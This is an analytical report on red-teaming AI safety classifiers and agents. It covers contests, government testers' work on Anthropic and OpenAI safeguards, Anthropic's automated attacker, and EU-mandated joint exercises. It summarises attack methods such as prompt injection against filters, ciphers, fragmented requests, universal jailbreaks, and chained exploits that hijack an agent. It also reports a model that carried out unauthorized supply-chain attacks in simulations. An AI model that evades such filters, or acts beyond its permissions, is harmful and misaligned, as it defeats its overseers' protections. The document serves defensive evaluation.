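Organizers can change these incentives. In both contests, a target lost 15 percent of its value each time another team beat it, so after ten teams had beaten it, it was worth about a fifth of its original value. This drew attackers toward defenses that had held up. Microsoft went further with a blocklist that forced participants to find new attacks in the second phase. Organizers could also pay for each new technique against each layer, although they would need a reliable way to distinguish a new technique from a rewording of an old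 one.

Rivalry mostly delays the sharing of information rather than preventing it. During a contest, a team that finds a weakness has good reason to hide it, so others may spend days rediscovering it. Afterwards, the organizers have everyone's attempts and can publish them, as the organizers of SaTML, LLMail-Inject and Gandalf did. Abdelnabi and colleagues had a model sort the successful attacks from their second phase into twelve families and write 500 new attacks. Of these, 90 worked against GPT-5.4-mini and 10 against GPT-5.2. The shared log was still useful against newer models, but it came too late to help blue teams fix their filters during the contest.

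Competitions bring in far more people than a company could employ, and those people have no stake in the defense. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues examined twelve published defenses, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. They held a contest with more than 500 participants, who succeeded in every scenario, while a fixed set of known attacks succeeded in none. The researchers studied each defense by itself, so the results don't show that a stack of defenses would also have failed, but they are strong evidence against relying on a few standard attacks, whether a joint exercise or a separate red team runs them.

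Large contests also allow comparisons between developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on one in the spring of 2025 that tested 22 models under concealed names, including some unreleased ones. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Participants saw the conversation leading up to the attack and the exact action they had to trigger, but each got a different set of false names for the models. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are for whole models and don't show which layers failed.

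The overall success rate depends on which attempts are counted. The 8,648 successes were 3.2 percent of all attempts, but 12.8 percent of the attempts that participants submitted for judging after seeing what the model had done.

Dziemian and colleagues found that a small group of skilled attackers had a disproportionate influence on the results, so the number of participants overstates how many people did the useful work. The contest was also only partly independent, because developers whose models were tested helped design and sponsor it, and some of their employees are among the paper's authors. Still, the attackers had no reason to protect any developer's reputation.

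Recruiting enough good attackers has become harder. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the best performer on the company's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne who was good at tricking chatbots. Attacks on AI agents now require more technical skill, and Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, said that fewer people are able and willing to do the work. Prizes have grown from $40,000 in the contest with 464 people to $300,000 in one that ran until November 2026. The sponsor of the later contest, Reflection AI, calls it a bug bounty in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). According to the same report, Gray Swan had held six rounds of its regular injection contest by August 2026, so at least some of its attackers have had plenty of practice.

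On this evidence, competitions are better at showing that a defense can be beaten than at mapping its weaknesses. LLMail-Inject did much of this mapping anyway, because its organizers controlled the defenses and recorded each stage. Most public contests can't do this for a commercial model, since only the developer can see or switch off its layers. Kahn reports that Gray Swan also runs private contests for the leading AI companies, sometimes on models with their safeguards removed. These could help a company separate the effect of one layer from that of another, but participants sign nondisclosure agreements, so outsiders are unlikely to see the results.

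## Case reports from testers who were shown the defenses

Contestants usually see only a chatbot's answers, or at best which stage stopped them. Two government bodies have seen far more: Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They test models under voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and their staff discuss the weaknesses they find with the companies' engineers. Both companies published accounts of this work on September 12, 2025. These accounts probably describe the closest thing in print to a joint exercise on a major language model.

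### What Anthropic showed its testers

The testers attacked Constitutional Classifiers, the filters Anthropic uses to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the early versions, one filter checked the user's message and another checked the model's answer. Anthropic trains the filters on examples that a language model writes from a "constitution", a list of allowed and forbidden content, which allows, for example, recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. The filters work in addition to the model's own refusals.

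Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists what the testers received:

- Prototypes of the safeguards, so that testers could find weaknesses before release.
- Versions of the model ranging from unprotected to fully protected. Testers could get an attack to work on an unprotected model and then adapt it to stronger defenses. The unprotected answers also showed how much detail a jailbreak had lost.
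- Documents on the design of the safeguards, their known weaknesses and the exact content rules.
- Live classifier scores. A blocked message tells an attacker only that the attempt failed, while a score also shows how close it came.

The work covered several versions of the classifiers, before and after release, on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The two sides were in touch daily at critical times.

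The testers found five kinds of weakness. They used prompt injection against the classifiers, which can work because a filter built from a language model may follow instructions in the text it is supposed to judge. They disguised harmful requests with ciphers and split harmful text into pieces that looked innocent. They built a program that improved a weak jailbreak until it became universal, meaning that the same strategy worked on most harmful questions in a field. They also developed a sophisticated universal jailbreak that encoded harmful conversations in a way the filters missed.

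### How this compares with a joint exercise

The electricity supplier's exercise had six main steps. Anthropic's account covers some of them well and leaves out others.

| Step in a joint exercise | What Anthropic reports |
|---|---|
| Share plans and designs | Testers had the design, known weaknesses and content rules |
| Predict which layer will react | Nothing |
| Watch the defenses during the attack | Testers saw live scores |
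| Record how each layer responded | Testers had versions with different safeguards, but Anthropic published no coverage table |
| Repair and repeat the attack | Anthropic made repairs and supplied newer versions, but published no retest results |
| Test legitimate requests | Nothing |

Anthropic may keep a coverage table internally. It has good reason not to publish a detailed one, since attackers could use it to learn which techniques get past which filter. But the account doesn't even give the number of weaknesses or the share Anthropic fixed. UK AISI has said only that its biosecurity testing with Anthropic and OpenAI revealed "dozens of vulnerabilities".

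The account also mostly covers information given to the attackers, whereas a joint exercise informs the defenders too. Anthropic mentions frequent technical discussions but doesn't say whether its engineers watched attacks as they happened, so it is hard to judge how much the engineers learned beyond what a written report would have told them.

### Single repairs and a redesign

Most of the findings led Anthropic to fix particular weaknesses. It patched the prompt injection problem, improved cipher detection and adjusted its filters to catch fragmented text. A separate red-team report with the successful prompts attached could have led to the same fixes.

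Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which assesses protections for models that might help people with basic scientific training make weapons, estimates that adjusting a classifier often takes 1 to 10 days. In one trial, Anthropic split about 16,000 red-team prompts by date and had a language model write variations on the earlier attacks. Training on those variations reduced the attack success rate on the later prompts from 11 percent to 0.53 percent, but raised false positives on a set of advanced biology questions from 17.9 to 21.5 percent. Creating the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, though deployment could add days. The trial used saved prompts and did not require consulting the attackers.

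The encoded universal jailbreak led to a much larger change. Anthropic restructured its safeguards because it decided that blocking this one attack would leave the underlying weakness in place. The May report allows weeks to months for changes of that size.

The better argument for working together is that testers can help engineers understand an attack. To choose between a patch and a redesign, engineers need to know why the attack works and whether similar attacks would work too. Testers who have tried many variations while watching the scores know a lot about this, including which changes made no difference. A report of only the successful prompts would leave out most of that knowledge. Still, Anthropic doesn't describe the discussions that led to the redesign, and a good written report could also have explained the cause.

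*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two classes of attack that exploited the separation between Anthropic's input and output filters. Reconstruction attacks scattered a harmful request through harmless text for the model to reassemble, so the input filter missed it. Obfuscation attacks made the model answer in disguised language, which the output filter sometimes couldn't interpret because it hadn't read the request. Anthropic replaced both filters with an "exchange classifier" that reads the request together with the answer as the model writes it.

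This redesign replaced two columns of a coverage table with one, whereas a patch would have changed a single cell. Cunningham and colleagues thank CAISI, UK AISI and the research group FAR.AI for testing various versions, but they don't connect the exchange classifier to the jailbreak in the September account. It is therefore plausible but unconfirmed that the government testers prompted the redesign.

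### What the same two institutes found at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes findings and repairs in more detail. CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, which browses websites and operates a computer for its user. CAISI staff had early access, which helped them understand the design, and they later attacked the released product.

CAISI found two software vulnerabilities that at first seemed useless because of OpenAI's other protections. Its testers then combined them with an attack that hijacks the AI agent, and the combination worked about half the time. Under certain conditions, it could have let an attacker control the computers available to the agent in that session and impersonate the user on websites the user had logged into. CAISI reported the problem immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

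A coverage table based on testing each technique alone could have listed both vulnerabilities as blocked. Coverage tables for joint exercises therefore need rows for combinations of attacks, especially ordinary software flaws combined with attacks on the model. The speed of the repair is weaker evidence for joint work, since testers who work separately can also report a serious flaw on the day they find it.

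UK AISI's work with OpenAI on biological misuse looked like a joint exercise. It began in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave the testers models with some guardrails removed, prototypes, its internal rules, and the written reasoning of its monitor, a language model that decides whether to block an answer. It also switched off selected layers so that testers could examine others. The teams met about once a week, and OpenAI built new test configurations in response to the results.

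UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, to others by fixing its policy enforcement, and to others by retraining classifiers. Several configuration faults had let harmful content enter or leave the system without passing through moderation. The supplier's filter had the same kind of fault, in that nobody had connected it to uploads. OpenAI found end-to-end testing especially useful for catching such faults.

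UK AISI found seven universal attacks on ChatGPT Agent over four rounds of testing and repair, according to OpenAI's July 2025 system card, a public safety report. OpenAI patched all seven and planned to send the updated system back for more testing. The system card does not give the time each repair took.

The system card also comes closer than Anthropic's account to a published coverage table, because it has a result for each layer:

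- The model alone gave safe responses to 88 percent of difficult prompts written by biology experts and 97 percent of a high-risk sample resembling real traffic.
- A first filter, which looks for biology-related content, found 96 percent of it.
- The monitor caught 84 percent of the dangerous content in a difficult test set, but about 35 percent of what it flagged was acceptable.
- Account reviewers received two days of red-team traffic and banned every active tester.

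These results come from different test sets, and OpenAI doesn't break them down by attack technique, so they don't show how many attacks would get past all four layers or which technique would work best.

OpenAI reports that UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end of the exercise. Universal attacks then required sophisticated methods, and developing one triggered so many moderation flags that an ordinary user would probably have been caught and banned. But OpenAI had disabled bans for the testers, so it didn't show how an attacker would respond to losing an account. In *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical review of the system card, ailabwatch doubts that bans would be effective.

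The Decoder reported that UK AISI developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, and that it worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version, so the exercise did not show whether the update worked.

OpenAI reported in July 2026 that UK AISI had found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing so far, often within hours. The jailbreaks seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each one, and UK AISI expected further testing to turn up similar attacks.

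OpenAI didn't publish retest results for those jailbreaks, but it did for one that its own automated search found. With blocking turned off, the jailbroken model solved 83 percent of a set of hacking tasks, about the same as without the jailbreak. With the initial safeguards on, it solved 10 percent, and after further repairs it solved none. This is good evidence that the repairs stopped this attack, but UK AISI expects similar jailbreaks, so the result may not apply to other attacks.

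### Tests with less access

Anthropic's February 2025 public challenge gave participants much less information. They had a week to get a protected version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons, and an automatic grader told them whether an answer was detailed enough. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. For five days, nobody passed all eight questions. Four participants then did, and Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak. The 339 were the people who passed at least one question, out of 13,960 who tried, so the failure rate depends heavily on which group is counted as the attackers.

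Anthropic learned from the challenge which types of attack succeeded, including ciphers that got past the output classifier, but it published no results from the challenge for each layer. A separate automated test was more useful for measuring what the layers contributed. Claude alone blocked 14 percent of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, and Claude with the two classifiers blocked more than 95 percent. The difference is what the classifiers together added to the model's refusals.

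The May safeguards report estimated that the four people who completed the challenge each needed at least 33 hours, and that they averaged 50. Anthropic also replayed successful attacks from an earlier bug bounty, in which it paid people to find jailbreaks. The new classifiers blocked 98.3 percent of these, compared with 93.1 percent for the previous system. But Anthropic counted an attack as blocked if the filters stopped either the prompt or the answer, so readers can't tell which filter was responsible. Anthropic cautioned that the deployed system might be easier to break, because the classifiers in the challenge were larger and caused more false positives than the ones it deployed.

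Testing *Constitutional Classifiers++* produced far more information about layers. Anthropic paid outside attackers up to $35,000 to break successive versions. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | High-risk jailbreaks | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
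|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

In the final system, a probe that reads the model's internal activity screens every conversation and sends about 5.5 percent to a second classifier. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on this system, and none found a jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight questions in sufficient detail.

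The final system had the lowest rate of high-risk jailbreaks, but the counts are small. If it were as vulnerable as the oldest system, chance would produce a result this favorable about 15 percent of the time. Anthropic also changed the rewards, half the questions and the protected model between some rounds. The evidence that the final system costs less is much stronger than the evidence that it is more secure.

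Cunningham and colleagues replayed about 7,000 saved red-team exchanges against the classifiers, one at a time and in pairs. The probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a separate classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two separate classifiers. A coverage table should allow this kind of comparison, which Anthropic made from saved attacks without the attackers' help.

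Bounty participants found no jailbreak that got all eight questions answered against the two classifiers in sequence, but experts outside the program did, using automated tools and considerable effort. Cunningham and colleagues don't identify the experts or describe their access. The experts could have had better tools, more skill or inside information. Their success is a reason not to treat a bounty with no winners as proof of security.

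### Access is not the same as cooperation

Testers who saw more of the defenses generally reported more serious failures:

| Test | What testers could see | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public challenge | Answers and an automatic grade | One in about 3,700 hours |
| Anthropic's bounty on its final system | Answers, sample questions and grading rules | None in about 1,736 hours |
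| UK AISI on early versions of ChatGPT Agent | The monitor's reasoning and internal rules | Seven over four rounds |
| UK AISI on GPT-5.6 | The monitor's reasoning, exact rules and live classifier labels | Some in every round, often within hours |

The comparison doesn't establish that cooperation caused the difference, because the tests covered different models and kinds of harm, and the government teams were specialists. Testers with live scores should also find more weaknesses even if they never speak to an engineer, just as Zhang and colleagues' automated attacker did better when it could see more. OpenAI acknowledges that UK AISI used its access to find some failures that would be much harder for real attackers to discover.

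The case reports also lack a comparison group, and the companies chose what to publish. The institutes' own statements do little to correct this, since NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) and UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* both refer readers to the companies' posts for details.

A company could separate the two effects by giving equally skilled teams the same documents, scores and switches. One team would talk to the engineers every day, and the other would submit a report at the end. The engineers would repair a separate copy of the system after each test, and a new team would attack both copies. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave four private testing organizations live feedback and the monitor's reasoning, but it also worked with all of them on repairs over more than a month, so their results can't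 separate the two effects.

The time needed to break a model is another possible measure of progress. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about UK AISI's work, Davies compares two models released six months apart. His team broke the first in about 10 minutes with a publicly known attack and needed more than seven hours to break the second. He attributes the increase to targeted investment by the companies, and calls the measure rough. On another model, the safeguards against biological misuse took about five hours to break and those against other kinds of harm took about 10 minutes, so the gains may be limited to the areas companies targeted.

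Repeated tests by the same team can mislead in either direction. Engineers may learn to block that team's favorite methods, which makes the system look stronger than it would to a new team. The team also gets better at attacking and learns more about the system, which makes real improvements look smaller. As ailabwatch points out, once a company has fixed the flaws its testers found, readers don't know how hard it would be to find new ones.

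Giving testers deep access also creates security risks. OpenAI has disclosed incidents in which its models reached the public internet during outside evaluations with reduced safeguards. In one, UK AISI had deliberately enabled internet access and disabled the cyber classifiers. Although that evaluation tested the model's capabilities rather than the filters, a joint exercise that switches off layers needs similar precautions.

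### Can testers stay independent?

Testers who work closely with a company may be less willing to criticize it. The company grants them access voluntarily, and they may fear losing that access after a damaging report. They may also come to share the engineers' assumptions, or have to judge a repair they suggested.

The institutes' official roles add to this concern. When NIST announced the original agreements, it said the US institute planned to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements, which would make it an adviser as well as a tester. CAISI's stated mission includes helping American developers protect their innovations. In *Will OpenAI sharing future AI models early with the government improve AI*, Schwartz argues that early government testing could increase public trust, but that OpenAI's lobbying for favorable rules could undermine the institute's purpose.

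There is some evidence against the worry. OpenAI's own system card reports that UK AISI broke GPT-5.6 in every round and expected to find more jailbreaks. UK AISI also publishes criticism itself, reporting in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Close contact therefore hasn't prevented the institute from delivering bad news, although outsiders can't know what it left out.

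Testers kept at a distance can't tell which layer stopped them. Anthropic addresses this by using both approaches, with bug bounties to attract many kinds of attackers and specialist teams to find subtler problems. This helps, but the company still runs the bounty and decides which results to publish.

A more direct safeguard would be to have a second team, with the same access but no part in the repairs, run the final test and publish its own results. Testers who help with repairs could then keep their daily contact with the engineers. The company would have to give the second team the exact version it plans to release and enough time to test it. With GPT-5.5, a configuration problem prevented a final check of that version.

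## Whether exercise scores match attacks on deployed models

In November 2026, Anthropic published a report on Anvil, an automated red team it built from its Claude models. The report compares test results with the success of real users' attacks on Anthropic's live models, so readers can check whether a good exercise score corresponds to fewer successful attacks in practice. 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese press account, gives the main figures.

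Anvil runs many Claude sessions in parallel to attack a protected model. Researchers can give a session an opening strategy, and the session then adapts its attacks to the model's responses. Anthropic wanted a faster attacker because it has only hours or days to test a model before release, while outsiders have weeks or months afterward to look for a weakness. Anthropic has used Anvil on safeguards for biology, cybersecurity and the model's hidden reasoning.

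### Three measurements of the same kind of filter

Claude models can reason privately before they answer. A competitor that extracts this reasoning in bulk can train its own model on it, so Anthropic runs classifiers that block attempts to obtain it. To test the classifiers, researchers gave the protected models problems in mathematics, science and programming, and graded how completely the hidden reasoning appeared in the answers. They counted only leaks above a preset severity.

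Anthropic measured successive versions of these classifiers by replaying a fixed set of attacks, having Anvil run new attacks that adapted to the defense, and calculating how often extraction succeeded in real traffic.

| Measurement | Model | Earlier version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay: fixed attacks that the classifier missed | – | 31.5% | 0.4% |
| Adaptive: requests Anvil needed for half its sessions to produce a substantial leak | Opus 5.5 | 2,631 | 9,003 |
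| Adaptive: the same | Fable 5.1 | 1,254 | 3,764 |
| Live: success rate of extraction | Opus 5 | 18.6% | 8.1% |
| Live: the same | Fable 5.1 | 33.8% | 0% |

Every measure improved, but by very different amounts. Misses on replayed attacks fell almost eightyfold, while a new attack became only about three times as expensive. On Opus 5, the live success rate fell by just over half. The replay result alone would have suggested that the problem was nearly solved, but about one in twelve live attempts on Opus 5 still succeeded.

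Replay tends to overstate how well a repair works because the stored attacks don't change, whereas a real attacker who gets blocked will try something else. The engineers may also have trained the new classifier on those attacks or similar ones. Nasr and colleagues' contest showed that people can break defenses that stop a fixed set of known attacks. In a long conversation, the new model may also answer the third message differently, so that the stored fourth message no longer makes sense and the attack fails for a reason unrelated to the classifier.

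Replay is still worth running after every update because it takes little effort. If the miss rate jumps from 0.4 to 5 percent, the update has probably reintroduced an old vulnerability.

None of the three measurements shows the false-positive rate, which Cunningham and colleagues measured on live traffic for an earlier set of classifiers.

### What a live success rate leaves out

The three measurements also quantify different things, so averaging them into one score would be meaningless. The replay rate is a share of stored attacks, and the adaptive figure is a cost. The live rate must be a share of the extraction attempts that Anthropic recognized, because successful extractions cannot have made up a third of all requests to Fable 5.1.

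A live rate therefore depends on how well the company recognizes attacks. If neither the classifiers nor the monitoring detects a successful attack, the company counts it as neither a success nor an attempt. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring layer in which Claude assesses each conversation right after responding. On Claude Fable 5, it flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1 percent. Since June 2026 it has detected large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. Adding a monitor like this can suddenly change a company's measured attack success rate even if its defenses stay the same.

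The rate also depends on who is attacking. Suppose skilled attackers make 100 attempts and succeed 30 percent of the time, while unskilled ones make another 100 and succeed 2 percent of the time. The overall rate is 16 percent. If the skilled attackers move to another company's model, the rate drops to 2 percent even though the filter hasn't changed.

Fable 5.1's zero is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. No successes in 1,000 attempts would be good evidence that the true success rate is below about 0.3 percent, but none in 20 would be compatible with a rate as high as 14 percent. A company with few recognized attacks could add a test sample that resembles real traffic, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT Agent, though the people who assemble it will mostly include attacks they already know.

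Some live traffic may bypass the filters. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that roughly 50,000 contractors had access to Claude through a setting meant only for internal use. The setting turned off both blocking and logging, so anyone looking for misuse afterwards had to go back to the raw transcripts. The classifiers gave no protection in those chats, however well they had done in tests, and a success rate calculated from their logs would have left those chats out. The electricity supplier made the same mistake on a much smaller scale when it didn't connect its input filter to uploads. A red team can catch this only if it tests each route into the live system as well as the filter.

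### Why the fall in live attacks doesn't prove that the repair worked

Anthropic acknowledges that it made other improvements over the same period and cannot attribute the lower live rates entirely to Anvil. It claims only a correlation between the test results and live attacks.

One of those improvements could have had a large effect. *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) describes new methods against companies that covertly harvest Claude's output to train their own models, often through networks of fraudulent accounts. Early evidence suggested the methods had cut the amount of harvested data by around 90 to 99 percent. *Anthropic Says New Claude Defenses Cut AI Reasoning Extraction* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes the same result as a reduction in suspected extraction of reasoning, which the classifiers are meant to prevent. If the new methods drove away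 the most capable extractors, the live success rate could have fallen even with the old classifiers.

The amount of harvested data and the success rate are also easy to confuse. If 1,000 attempts produce 186 leaks before the changes and 100 attempts produce 8 leaks after them, the success rate has fallen by 57 percent and the number of leaks by 96 percent. Most of the drop in leaks would come from fewer attempts, which a test of the classifiers doesn't measure.

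The comparison is weaker still because Fable 5.1 is the only model for which Anthropic has both adaptive and live results. Its other adaptive results are for Opus 5.5, and its other live results are for Opus 5. With so few models and versions, anything that improved steadily over those months would correlate with the test scores.

A company could get better evidence by giving the new classifier to a random half of its accounts. The trial would have to be brief, because attackers with many accounts might notice which ones had the weaker filter and concentrate on those. A safer option is to run the new classifier on all traffic in log-only mode while the old one does the blocking. This would show what each classifier catches on the same live attacks, but not how attackers would respond once the new one started blocking them.

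Anvil differs from most live attackers. Its success rate generally rises with the ability of the Claude model behind it, and it runs with that model's safeguards off. When Anthropic switched those safeguards on, they stopped 97 percent of Anvil's sessions, 85 percent at the first request, so someone with an ordinary Claude account would have trouble running a copy of Anvil. Its results probably overstate what most attackers can do now. They are more useful as a warning about what attackers could do with an equally capable model without safeguards.

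### A faster rerun

Running Anvil from scratch against each new version of the reasoning classifiers took about a day. Anthropic reduced this to three hours with a bank of 79 sessions, each pairing a task with a strategy that had worked before, so that Anvil can start from the known strategy instead of rediscovering it. The versions of the defense ranked in the same order on the shorter test as on the longer one.

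This matters for joint exercises because one of their main advantages over a report delivered at the end is that defenders can repair and retest quickly. With a three-hour test, an engineer can change a filter in the morning and know by the afternoon whether the change helped, without keeping human attackers on call. The supplier could build its own small bank from the letters and conversations that got through in the first exercise.

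A short test that ranks two filters in the right order is enough for choosing between them, but it may not accurately estimate how often attacks will succeed. Seventy-nine sessions are also too few to distinguish similar defenses. If attacks succeed in half of the sessions, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points.

The bank will also become outdated. Its strategies worked against earlier defenses, and a new classifier could do well against all of them but badly against a strategy nobody has tried. Repeated tuning on the same sessions makes this worse. In the experiment by Skye and Eam, which Anvil inspired, the repaired model exceeded its limit on extra refusals on the new questions but not on the ones used for tuning. A company that uses the three-hour test every day should still run the full search before a release and add whatever it finds to the bank.

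### What people found that Anvil missed

Before it published the results on hidden reasoning, Anthropic had compared Anvil with the participants in its bug bounties. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in February 2026 the company set a goal of having an internal method that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all the bounty participants combined, for classifiers against chemical and biological weapons. It had "moderate confidence" of meeting the goal by January 2027. It declared the goal complete on October 6, after comparing Anvil with bounties on its biological weapons classifiers that ran from April 20 to September 11.

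According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests*, Anthropic compared Anvil's result with the best human submission for each of 24 combinations of eight questions and three generations of classifiers. Anvil found a more severe jailbreak in 23 and tied in the other, usually within 24 to 48 hours. In one of the bounties, people worked for 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a high-severity jailbreak for only one of the eight questions and weaker ones for three others.

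Comparing results by number of requests is fairer than comparing them by clock time, which favors a program that runs many sessions at once. Anvil's jailbreaks were also more severe on average for the same number of requests. In the tests on hidden reasoning, Anvil found its first substantial leak after 435 requests, while human experts needed about 102,200. The worst leaks were about equally severe. A first success can be partly luck, so Anvil's later total is stronger evidence. After about 102,200 requests, it had succeeded on at least 38 of 76 tasks.

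A comparison of attack variety gives different results. Anthropic sampled the attack records from the biological tests, had Claude describe the strategy in each, and sorted the descriptions into 54 groups.

| Who used the strategy | Groups |
|---|---|
| Both people and Anvil | 30 |
| Only people | 18 |
| Only Anvil | 6 |

Human attackers used 48 of the 54 strategies (89 percent), and Anvil used 36 (67 percent). A coverage table based only on Anvil's attacks would miss a third of the known strategies, and one based only on the human attacks would miss a ninth. Either team could test every strategy it knew and wrongly report full coverage. Anvil beat the bounty participants' best jailbreaks but did not match their collective range of strategies. Anthropic's test for completing the goal was whether the internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate", which left the company to decide how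 much variety should count.

The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many strategies both missed. People used 30 of Anvil's 36 strategies, or 83 percent. If they also used 83 percent of all the strategies that exist, the total would be about 58, leaving four that neither side tried. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. It probably underestimates the total here, because some strategies are easier for anyone to think of and researchers can give Anvil strategies that people have already found, both of which increase the overlap.

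Anvil was generally better than people at carrying out a strategy. It had the higher average score in 21 of the 30 shared groups, and its six unique groups had a median score of 0.65, compared with 0.38 for the 18 that only people used. The lower median doesn't show that Anvil skipped those 18 because they were poor strategies, and a coverage table should include them even if they always fail. Since Anvil did better with most of the shared groups, it might also do better with some of the 18. Anthropic could find out by giving them to Anvil as opening strategies.

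The count of 54 depends on how finely Claude divided the strategies, a difficulty He and colleagues also faced when they measured strategy coverage in training. The groups come from samples, so a strategy listed as "only people" might appear elsewhere in Anvil's records. These problems affect the exact numbers more than the main finding, which gives the supplier a good reason to use both kinds of attacker and combine their lists before calculating any coverage figure.

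### Eleven successes or two

In the cybersecurity tests, the protected model had to carry out an attack in a simulated environment without triggering the classifiers. Anvil got Opus 5 to complete the great majority of the tasks, so its success rate is of little use for comparing defenses. The number of messages is more informative. Most tasks took 100 to 1,000 messages with the safeguards off and 1,000 to 10,000 with them on, and the largest increase was 28-fold. The extra messages could matter a good deal if account monitoring suspends users after a few flags.

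Anthropic also invited outside experts to attack six tasks on each of four protected model endpoints. They tried 22 of the 24 combinations and reported success in 11. Anthropic read the logs and found that in nine of the 11, the experts had used another model with weaker safeguards or none to write or run the attack code. Under Anthropic's strict definition, which requires the protected model to complete every step by itself, the experts' success rate drops from 50 percent to 9 percent. Anvil succeeded in all 24 combinations.

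If everyone had agreed on the strict definition beforehand, the experts could have avoided other models or reported those results separately. A joint exercise would make this easier to settle, because a defender watching the logs would see on the first day that the experts were using a second model. A separate red team might have reported 11 successes without the logs needed to check them.

But the strict definition excludes attacks in which the protected model does only part of the work, and a company should want to know about those. Real attackers can use any model they like, and may need the protected one for only the hardest step. A company can check whether the protected model helped by giving the other model the same task alone. The protected model gave the attacker real help if the other model fails, and added nothing if it succeeds. Anthropic takes this approach in the capability-gain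 axis of its own draft severity scale. The nine rejected results might belong in a third category, "succeeded with help", rather than among the failures.

Criteria set in advance can still leave room for argument. Anthropic set the eight levels of its 2025 public challenge beforehand, and two of the winning methods clearly passed them all. Someone still had to judge how general each method was, and HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes one as universal and the other as "borderline-universal".

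Getting past a filter isn't always a success for the attacker. Anthropic sets the cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5 to block some probably harmless requests as a safety margin. A tester who gets one of these answered has beaten the classifier without obtaining anything the company considers very dangerous. Testers and defenders therefore need to agree on which requests count as harmful and what counts as an answer.

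In all these comparisons, Anthropic built the defense, ran the automated attacker and judged the human results. Rejecting nine of the experts' claimed successes made Anvil look much better than the experts. It did little to make the classifiers look secure, because Anvil had broken them in every combination. The log review may well have been correct, but a review that examines only claimed successes can only lower the count. An outside judge could also read the logs of the failed attempts, apply the same definition of success to Anvil, and publish the count with and without the help of other models.

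## Who has adopted joint exercises, and what rules and surveys show

EU law requires some European financial firms to hold joint exercises. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), these firms must undergo threat-led penetration testing, in which testers imitate the attackers most likely to target each firm. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which sets out the procedure, requires a secret attack followed by a joint exercise.

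### Compulsory tests at financial firms

The rules apply mainly to firms whose failure would disrupt many others. These include systemically important banks, the clearing houses that stand between buyers and sellers, leading trading venues, the largest insurers, and payment firms that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years. The authority in charge can exempt a firm whose risks don't justify a test, or add a firm of another kind. Significant institutions must run a test at least every three years, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025).

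The procedure follows TIBER-EU, the European Central Bank's framework for such tests:

| Stage | Time | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Up to 6 months to define the scope | A small control team inside the firm chooses what to test and hires the testers |
| Threat intelligence | Usually about 4 weeks | Outside analysts propose attacks, and the control team's leader picks at least three |
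| Covert attack | At least 12 weeks | The red team attacks live systems without the blue team's knowledge |
| Reports | Red team within 4 weeks of the attack's end, blue team within 10 | Each side gives its account of the attack |
| Replay and joint exercise | Within the same 10 weeks | Both teams repeat the attack and its defense, then explore further topics together |
| Repair plan | Within 8 weeks of the authority's acceptance of the reports | The firm lists each weakness and its planned repair |

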